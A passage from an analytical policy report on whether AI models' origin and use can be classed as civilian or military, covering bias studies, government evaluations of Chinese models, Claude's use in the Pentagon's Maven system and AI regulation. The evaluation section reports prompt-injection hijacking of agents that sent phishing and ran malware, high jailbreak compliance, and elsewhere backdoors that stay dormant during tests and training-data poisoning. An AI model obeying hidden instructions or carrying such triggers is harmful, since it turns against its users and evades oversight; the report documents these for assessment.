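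The value of these measurements therefore depends heavily on the rule being checked. O'Gara and colleagues argue that verifiable reports could ease security dilemmas, because rivals who can see that others are obeying a rule have less reason to race. This is plausible for a limit on large training runs, where the breach is itself a type of computation, but much less plausible for a promise to use AI only for civilian purposes, since a country could break that promise without changing anything these sensors measure.

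## Tests of models: what a model's country of origin predicts

Sensors on a chip cannot show how a model will behave in use, so a government has to test the model to find out. If the model is open-weight, the government can download and test it without the developer's help. Judging a model by its developer's country takes less time than testing it, but works only if models from one country behave alike and differently from models made elsewhere.

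### Seven disputes, eleven models

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models about seven subjects on which the United States and China disagree, including Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea. The revised version of the paper covers newer models: five from Chinese companies, five from American companies and one from Mistral in France.

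Each subject had one statement. The Taiwan statement was that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability in the strait than to undermine it. Half the time, the researchers swapped "preserve" and "undermine". If a model agreed with both versions, its two scores cancelled out, because it had shown only that it tends to agree. Mistral's model agreed with statements more readily than any other, but its final score was close to neutral.

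The models chose one of four answers, ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The researchers asked every question in English and Mandarin, 64 times in each form with different surrounding words, and collected 19,712 answers. They scored each answer from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American).

The five Chinese models averaged −0.746, and all five scored below zero, the neutral point. The American models averaged +0.12 and ranged from −0.28 for Google's Gemini to +0.52 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The estimated effect of a Chinese rather than an American developer was −0.867, which is the difference between the two averages and a little over a fifth of the scale.

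That estimate is based on only ten models, however many times each one answered. Every Chinese model scored below every American one. Of the 252 ways to split ten models into two groups of five, only 2 separate them so completely, one in each direction. This is decent evidence of a difference, but it doesn't give a good estimate of its size. The least pro-China Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM, scored only 0.07 below Gemini. Every company except OpenAI, which had two models, had only one in the comparison, so the study can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of each company's training methods. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, call the result an association.

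The gap also varies by subject. It was 1.50 on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar, because both groups gave answers that counted as pro-China. The gap averaged 1.25 across the three subjects that concern sovereignty and 0.26 across the two economic ones. A researcher asking only about economics might have concluded that a developer's country hardly matters.

Language had almost as large an effect as country. All 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 on average. Portuguese shifted their answers by only 0.12, so the effect is mostly specific to Mandarin. If both groups shifted by the average amount, a typical American model would score about −0.30 in Mandarin and a typical Chinese model about −0.33 in English.

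### Voting at the United Nations

In July 2026, Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, reported a very different result in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*. Chupilkin gave four models the full texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946. He instructed them to judge only the content, not to assume that they represented any country, and to answer with just "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

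Chupilkin then placed the models on the same scale as real governments, using a method that puts states close together if they vote alike on the most divisive resolutions. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia in the period since 2001, and DeepSeek, the one Chinese model, was closest to France. All four were farthest from the United States. He concludes that a developer's country predicts little about a model's position.

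The studies conflict most over DeepSeek, which was the most pro-China of the 11 models in the first study and the most pro-American of the four in the second. The researchers used different versions of DeepSeek, which is one possible explanation, since a developer can change a model's political answers between releases.

One difference is the task, since Guey and colleagues asked about points of dispute between two rivals, whereas UN resolutions often combine widely shared aims with contested details. In 2020 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. All four models supported it, which a model could do without any sympathy for Russia.

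Chupilkin also used only English prompts, while half of the other study's questions were in Mandarin. Language can't fully explain the difference in results, because even the largest language effect Guey and colleagues measured would leave DeepSeek at about −0.5 in English.

Scoring may matter more. Chupilkin did not test reversed versions of the resolutions, so a model's general tendency to approve affects its result. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5, Claude Sonnet 77.8 and DeepSeek 37.8. His method accounts for some resolutions attracting more support than others, but it has no separate term for a respondent's tendency to approve. The United States opposed 2,104 resolutions that both China and Russia supported, so a model that supports most resolutions will be placed far from the United States whatever its politics. DeepSeek may look relatively pro-American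 partly because it opposes so many.

When Chupilkin compared the same votes by simply counting how often each model agreed with each government, the three American models were closest to China instead of Russia. He also points out that every text in the collection had already won a majority, so the models' agreement with most of them is less surprising than it looks.

The study included only one Chinese model, so it can disprove the rule that Chinese models always side with China, but it can't show how well country predicts behaviour in general. DeepSeek differed from the three American models, though not in the direction most people would have guessed. The two studies suggest that a developer's country predicts a model's answers about China's own territorial disputes fairly well, but predicts its answers about world affairs poorly.

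### Changing the sponsor's name

A second experiment from July 2026 held the policy constant and changed only the government supporting it. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) described two mundane but plausible schemes, a shared digital platform for customs and another for reporting cyber attacks. He told the models that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the scheme, and asked for an approval score out of 100. He then repeated the test, also asking for a short justification.

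| Model | US sponsor | Chinese sponsor | US sponsor, with justification | Chinese sponsor, with justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 80.5 | 66.6 | 82.2 | 70.2 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 72.0 | 54.5 | 72.0 | 53.9 |
| **Gemini** | 85.0 | 49.9 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| **DeepSeek** | 85.2 | 84.8 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

Country of origin seemed to predict the result well when the models gave only a number. The three American models marked the Chinese schemes down, and DeepSeek did not. This difference largely disappeared when the models had to justify their scores, which an auditor who asked only for numbers would not have seen. DeepSeek then marked the Chinese schemes down by about 13 points, much as GPT-5 did, and its justifications mentioned data sharing and trust.

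The experiment was small, with two policies and ten answers for each combination of policy and sponsor, but it shows why a single score for a model's "alignment" can mislead. American models rated a policy higher when Washington was named as its sponsor, yet in the UN test they supported many resolutions that Washington had opposed. A ministry may need to test separately whether a government's name changes a model's ratings and whether the model supports the policies that government favours.

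### The same model in another language

By September 2026, a further test had held the developer's country constant. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked three American models to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Ten statements favoured Russia's case and ten favoured Ukraine's. He subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian side from average agreement with the Russian side, giving a balance between −100 and 100.

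The models' answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that countries whose languages produced relatively pro-Russian answers tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

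The weakest leaning was −27 in Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic. Poor comprehension may explain this more than politics does, since it would probably make a model's answers less decided and bring the balance closer to zero. The gap between Ukrainian and Russian is harder to explain this way, because both languages have plenty of written material.

Chupilkin suspects that propaganda enters models' training text, although he did not trace any. He cites research that found Chinese state media in training data and showed that further training on it can change a model's answers. Such propaganda would also explain why American models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin. If he is right, some of the slant that people attribute to a developer's country comes from the language of training text that developers everywhere use.

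### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its duties include looking for security weaknesses and foreign influence in what NIST calls adversaries' systems (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name). CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December. In 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) and GLM-5.2 (CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). It also worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

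These evaluations measure three things that public debate often runs together:

| Model tested | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1** | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Far easier to hijack and to jailbreak than US models | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | No result | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
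| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | About eight months behind the US frontier | No result | No result |
| **GLM-5.2** | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier | Public hijacking attacks all failed; weaker than US models at blocking sensitive biology questions | No result |
| **Kimi K3** | Cyber only: 17 steps into a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models | Safeguards did not stop it from developing cyber attacks | No result |

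In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents running on the most secure of the three DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow such instructions, and in simulations the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's training to refuse. When a common jailbreak was used, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

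These large differences do not apply to every Chinese model. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. Attacks designed for GLM-5.2 were more successful, and it withstood fewer of those than the closed American models did but more than the other open-weight models did. Part of the apparent difference between countries may therefore be a difference between open and closed models. UK AISI compares models on this basis, measuring how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Safeguards are also a weak protection in any open-weight model, because users who run it themselves can remove them.

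Findings about capability go out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than an American model of similar ability. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Results also depend on which tests are used. V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's it matched one released eight months earlier. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand.

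There is less evidence on political content, since none of the three 2026 evaluations reports any. "Four times as many" can also describe a small number. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, one DeepSeek model matched misleading party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones. Kimi K2 Thinking had a wider gap between the two languages and almost no such content in Spanish or Arabic, which fits the academic studies' results on language.

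### Objections to the tests

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the 2025 evaluation a political hit piece. He develops uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument, but some of his points are good. CAISI looked for Chinese party narratives and did not test American models for American bias. A test like that can only ever find one kind of slant, whereas Guey and colleagues used a scale with two ends and found that some American models had a slant as well. Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't repeat them. (Keeping them private does stop developers from training on the questions.)

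Hartford also objects that the evaluation blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running its downloaded weights. The app sends a user's words to servers in China, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without sending anything anywhere. Political filters can also differ between the two. In early 2025 Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025), in *Echoes of Power*, put 50 questions to DeepSeek through its website, and it declined to answer six. They saw it begin answers and then replace them with a stock message, which suggests that the filter was in the website, not the model. CAISI made this distinction more clearly in later work. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that results from the developer's service might differ, especially for security.

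CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, contrary to his claim, since one of the four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. He is right that the evaluation reported no malicious code in DeepSeek's weights, but this is only modest reassurance, because a developer who planted a hidden instruction would design it to stay inactive during ordinary tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, but the same is true of any model whose developer one distrusts.

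Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went beyond the evaluation's results when he said it showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests compared particular Chinese and American models, and both are foreign to most of the world. CAISI was more careful. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's statement that including a model did not imply that it was better than any other, and that the measurements had known limitations.

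Doubts about the US centre's independence have since grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff answered to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. The earlier measurements may still be right, and the British institute's part in the Kimi K3 assessment is some check on them. But a country that wants to rely on such results would do well to repeat the most important tests itself.

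### Can anyone establish a model's lineage?

So far "origin" has meant the developer's country, but a product's abilities can come from a model developed elsewhere. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, is an American coding model built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from Moonshot. Such products may be common. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an investment firm's estimate that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and the House committee found that much of the use of Chinese models in the American economy is hard to track.

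Composer 2's lineage came out only because users noticed it, and a government could not count on that happening. How well a government could test a model's lineage itself would depend on its access to the model.

Anyone with the weights of both the product and the suspected base model can compare them directly. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derived model stays recognisably close to its base, while models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated weights. A developer could try to hide the connection by rearranging the weights without changing how the model works, or by training the model for much longer.

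Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private. Outsiders can then only send the same prompts to the product and to possible base models, and check whether their answers match more often than those of unrelated models. This is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar internet text often give the same answers. Testing more base models also makes false matches more likely. If a test wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, comparing one product with 200 possible base models would produce about two false matches.

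Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, causes a more basic difficulty because the new model may come to resemble the other without containing any of its weights. The House committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a test based on answers might trace a Chinese model such as DeepSeek to an American one. A government would have to decide whether that counts as lineage, and few officials who worry about Chinese models would be reassured by the American link.

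Even if customers knew a model's lineage for certain, they would still need to test the product's behaviour. Cursor says it did most of Composer 2's training itself, which could have made the model easier or harder to hijack than Kimi K2.5. A customer can find out only by running test attacks on Composer 2 itself. The model's answers about Taiwan matter much less, since programmers seldom ask a coding tool about such topics.

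### What the label is good for

A developer's country indicates which government can give the company orders, and it is relevant to where the company's own service may send data. It is also a reasonable basis for a first guess about how a model will answer questions about Taiwan or Xinjiang. In 2026 it was a rough guide to capability as well, since the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones in CAISI's results.

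Knowing a model's country of origin can't replace testing its security, because models from the same country differ too much. It also can't replace testing the model's political content in the language and version that people will use. A government that banned all foreign models wouldn't need to test them, but it would still need to test the models it allowed. A foreign ministry or a military staff would also need tests based on the kinds of decisions it makes. CSIS's *Hawkish AI* warns that general-purpose models often make inconsistent and escalatory choices in simulated crises, and recommends continuous evaluation before anyone uses them in foreign policy.

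None of these experiments provides evidence of military purpose. The models tested are general-purpose products, and a Chinese shopping assistant and a Chinese targeting aid could share the same base model and give the same answer about Taiwan. If 90 per cent of both civilian and military models from China had a pro-China slant, finding that slant in a Chinese model would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change an analyst's suspicion that the model is military. An analyst who had already allowed for the developer's nationality and then treated the slant as further evidence would be counting nationality twice.

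## Records of use: civilian models in armed forces

If whether a system is civilian or military depends on its user, as Hickey argues, the best evidence is a record of who used which model and for what. Armed forces leave quite a few such records in contracts, requests for bids, papers by their researchers and sometimes lawsuits with their suppliers. These records differ in how much they prove, since armed forces may request a model they never buy or buy one they hardly use.

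### Claude in the Iran campaign

In July 2025, the US Defense Department reached agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the companies were to help develop "AI workflows" for important national security missions, a description too vague to show how the models would be used. More details emerged later, largely because Anthropic and the department argued in public.

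The best-documented use is in the Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis platform built by the data company Palantir. Capital Brief reported that, during the American campaign in Iran in early 2026, unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven. Maven was using a vast amount of classified data to suggest targets and rank them in real time. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) then supported part of this account with a statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

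A commercial model was therefore in use in a war, well past the trial stage. But these reports do not separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's. Claude may have summarised reports for people who then chose targets, which is close to what an office worker does with a chatbot, or it may have proposed targets itself, which is much closer to operating a weapon.

### The dispute over terms of use

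Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording because it wanted its contract to rule out two uses, fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reports on court-released emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. They argued about these limits, not about whether the military could have the model.

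The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor insert itself into the chain of command. Amodei answered that the exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (both quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Both arguments have some merit. A ban on autonomous weapons leaves commanders free to decide nearly everything else. But somebody has to judge whether a particular weapon counts as autonomous, and if the company does so, it has a say in how the military fights.

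On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The military got six months to phase out Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks. Scientific American reports that OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after pressure from its staff and the public. These limits were much the same as those Anthropic had sought.

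Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and the courts split over it. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

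Anthropic is an American company, and Claude is a commercial product with no known foreign lineage. An analyst using any of the three senses of origin would not have expected the American government to call it a security risk. The government objected to the terms on which the company sold its model.

Michael said that by September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and that all the work on Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon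 has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had had no operational impact. Michael had led the failed negotiations and Sankar's company sells Maven, so neither was likely to say publicly that the new models were worse.

Still, the Pentagon managed to replace the language model inside Maven in roughly half a year. The classified data, the link to targeting and the chain of command all stayed the same. In this case the model was replaceable, and an observer would have learned little about Maven's purpose from knowing which model it ran. Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and it now wants several.

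### Chatbots for office work

Most military users probably encounter these models in much more routine settings. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work, already offered Google's Gemini when it added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. This platform is also in service, and the Pentagon announced it openly.

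Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent had very different experiences with GenAI.mil. One used it for everything possible and refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The other paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not read this official's inbox or build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. But a military task force had taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents in July, so what people could do evidently varied between units or tools.

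The twelvefold difference is one person's guess, but it suggests why counting users would be a bad way to estimate military gains or Hickey's conversion ratio. An official who must run a memo through a chatbot before a meeting counts as a user even if the memo doesn't improve.

### Chinese research papers

The first well-known Chinese case involved Meta's Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper published that June by Chinese researchers, including some from the Academy of Military Science, the main research institution of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned an early, 13-billion-parameter version of Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions and processing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop them because anyone could download the weights. The researchers compared ChatBIT favourably with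 other models without properly explaining the comparison, and their paper did not establish whether anyone had put the tool into service.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries Reuters' account of a larger review, covering more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases.

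Researchers at PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old when they published in 2025. In another case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

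Distillation is also an ordinary way of making a model smaller. The National University of Defence Technology used it to fit an image-processing model onto drones, so that they could navigate and help choose targets after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Sciences used it to run target recognition on field hardware in simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not name an American model in either case. These papers describe research and simulations, which are at a much earlier stage than equipment in service. The review therefore does not show 80 cases of Chinese soldiers using American AI.

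### What the PLA has asked to buy

By 2026 China's army had good domestic models to choose from. The joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP examined military purchasing records, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the notices:

| Date | Models named | Intended task |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | Zhipu's GLM | Running on a military office network, with local adaptation |
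| **January 2026** | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Development work on servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| **May 2026** | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax models | Developing software and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| **2 July 2026** | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records, and assisting with clinical decisions |
| **10 July 2026** | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems |

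All five notices describe what the PLA wanted, and the May document was only a request for comments. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The notices seem to move from office work towards command and hacking, but the committees chose which records to describe and were arguing for tighter restrictions, so five examples are weak evidence of a trend.

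The medical notice and the cyber range notice both come from the PLA and name DeepSeek, but any civilian hospital might set the medical task. Counting PLA notices that mention DeepSeek can therefore mislead, because it gives the two equal weight.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The PLA can download open weights on the same terms. Analysts can therefore infer almost nothing about military use from finding Qwen on a server or from finding no contract between Alibaba and the PLA.

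The committees also reported evidence closer to a direct tie. People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, at its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that this indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They could have been customers with a technical problem or partners in developing weapons.

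### Gaps in the record

All of this evidence came from written records rather than from examining a model or a chip. Journalists at The Intercept sued to get contract records for the four American companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Anthropic emails came out through a court. The Chinese evidence comes from purchasing notices and from academics who wanted to publish.

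This makes the two countries hard to compare. The American record includes use in combat because reporters had sources, officials answered questions and a supplier went to court. The Chinese record consists mostly of requests and experiments, perhaps only because nobody with knowledge of operations has talked. Both records omit secret programmes, and some of the House report's evidence is in a classified annex.

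A lack of public records should count only as weak evidence that an army does not use commercial models. If such use had a 30 per cent chance of leaving a public record, finding none would lower an initial estimate of 20 per cent that the army uses them to about 15 per cent.

Public records contain even less about performance. None gives an error rate for Claude in Maven or compares the targets that people chose with and without it. Officials' remarks about which chatbot soldiers like do not measure how well it performs. A purchase does not prove use either, because staff may still have to install the model, get security approval and learn to work with it, and can give up at any point. Invoices for computing time, user logs or evaluations from exercises would be much better evidence, but armed forces have good reasons not to publish them.

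### The case against looking only at catastrophic weapons

Surveillance and targeting, which Khlaaf and colleagues in 2024 accused policymakers of neglecting, are part of what armed forces call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). ISTAR involves finding people and things, tracking them and deciding which to attack.

Developers train commercial models partly on personal information scraped from the internet or obtained from data brokers. Businesses gather such data to sell advertising, but an intelligence service can use it to identify and follow people. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that commercial models can link ordinary personal data to surveillance systems and target lists. They also find no reliable way to remove the data once a model has learned from it, because attempts to make a model "unlearn" someone's records can help an attacker reconstruct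 them.

The safeguards favoured at the time did not address the military use of civilian models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no existing model had crossed such a compute threshold, so the rule did not cover the models armies were using. They also think restricting the release of weights achieves little, because attackers can query a model to extract its training data or to train an imitation of it.

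The 2024 paper "Mind the Gap" draws its evidence of foundation models in targeting largely from sales pitches. Microsoft had proposed using images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers interpret a battlefield, and the contractor Primer was advertising software to write targeting reports from public sources. The paper's evidence of actual harm comes from Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that it holds partly responsible for the heavy civilian death toll in Gaza. It acknowledges that none of the three is a foundation model. They were a precedent for error-prone targeting with personal data, and the paper was forecasting that commercial models would lead to the same problem.

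The forecast has held up well. Two years later, a commercial language model was part of a system that ranked targets in a war, while there is no comparable public record of an army using one to build a biological weapon. The explanation based on personal data is less convincing, because Maven drew on classified data that the military supplied. A model that had never seen private citizens' records could give an analyst much the same help if it could read and summarise. Removing personal data from the training data might protect civilians' privacy, but it would probably not have kept Claude out of Maven.

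The best reply to Khlaaf and colleagues is that compute thresholds and limits on weights serve a different purpose, which is to reduce the chance that anyone, including a terrorist, gains the means to kill on a huge scale. Governments want their own armed forces to do intelligence and targeting, and would not adopt a rule that stopped them. A safeguard that does nothing to limit surveillance can still be worth having if it helps prevent a pandemic. This reply is a weaker defense of the debate, which could have covered both dangers but mostly did not.

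The Chinese record partly supports each side of the dispute over restricting the release of model weights. Unit 96941 learned from GPT-3.5 without having its weights, as Khlaaf and colleagues would expect. But the PLA notice of May 2026 required models that work without an internet connection, which only someone who holds the weights can supply. The release of weights made that requirement easy to meet, so restrictions on release are less futile than Khlaaf and colleagues suggest.

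Khlaaf and colleagues propose that governments may need to keep military AI separate from commercial foundation models, mainly for security. An enemy could plant malicious examples in the web pages from which a model learns, or bribe one of the many contractors who rate its answers, and the buyer has no full record of those pages or contractors. Separation would also help with distinguishability, because an army that trained its own models would need its own data, chips and staff, which might be visible. However, Khlaaf and colleagues admit that military-only models would still make mistakes and could still leak what they had learned. An army would also fall behind if it could not use the best commercial models, which is why Michael wanted a choice of several. The Pentagon and the PLA have both chosen to use commercial models rather than keep military AI separate.

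### Two of Hickey's claims

In 2024, Hickey judged that military integration was very limited, which was probably a fair reading of the public evidence at the time. That was no longer true by March 2026 at the latest, when the Pentagon was using Claude in Iran. For China, public evidence shows serious interest across command, hacking and medicine, but not how much the models are used. Foundation models now rate higher on integration than when Hickey wrote, which makes close inspection riskier for the side being inspected.

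He also expected specialised military versions to help keep civilian and military use apart, though he was less sure of this for planning. The drone research partly supports him, because a small on-board model that only recognises targets looks less like a civilian product than a chatbot does. For larger models, the record contradicts him. Maven's users switched from one general-purpose commercial model family to another, and the PLA asked for Qwen and DeepSeek by name, as a company might.

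Some versions for armed forces differ from the public ones. GenAI.mil offers models that their developers have tuned for government. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request does not establish what OpenAI delivered. A model that seldom refuses would be, in a sense, a specialised version, and a tester could compare its answers with those of the public model. However, civilian developers also remove refusals from open-weight models, and a foreign tester would first need access to the military's copy.

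## Laws that sort AI models by stage, size and origin

Legislators usually have to act before anyone has a record of how an army or a company is using a model. They therefore sort AI by facts that are easier to check, such as how much computing power went into training or where a company has its headquarters. By December 2026 the main American and European rules stood as follows, with training measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

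| Rule | Test for membership | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US executive order, October 2023** | "Dual-use foundation model", defined by dangerous abilities; reporting from 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developers report training plans, security and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| **US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025** | Closed weights from 10²⁶ FLOP; chips sorted by destination | Export licences and national limits on chips | Not enforced; mostly rescinded November 2026 |
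| **US defence authorisation act, December 2025** | AI made by named Chinese companies | The Pentagon removes it from its systems | In force |
| **California's SB 53, September 2025** | "Frontier model": more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | Developers disclose how they manage risks | In force |
| **US executive order, June 2026** | "Covered frontier model", set by a classified test of cyber abilities | Voluntary government access before release | In force |
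| **US chip rule, November 2026** | Customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Licence needed for data centres that serve them on a large scale | In force; open for comment until January 2027 |
| **EU AI Act, 2024** | General-purpose models on the market; "systemic risk" presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Documentation for most; tests and incident reports for the largest | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

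### A definition and a number

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), first defined a dual-use foundation model in words. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

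In this definition, "dual use" meant useful and dangerous rather than civilian and military, so a model that sorted aerial photographs for an army might not have qualified. In a 2026 collection for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues observe that the definition left out surveillance and repression, which Khlaaf and colleagues had also accused policymakers of neglecting.

The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify into dangerous ones, regardless of any safeguards. Writing for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained why. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but removing its refusals may cost a few hundred. This part of the definition suits foundation models well because it covers what a model could become after cheap fine-tuning.

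The order required companies to report training they were only planning, and nobody can measure "high levels of performance" in a model that does not exist yet. The order therefore used compute thresholds until the Commerce Department could set better technical conditions. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower than the general one. A fairly small biology model could exceed it without having the tens of billions of parameters in the definition, so the definition and the thresholds did not cover quite the same models.

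Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. That is equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of its maximum.

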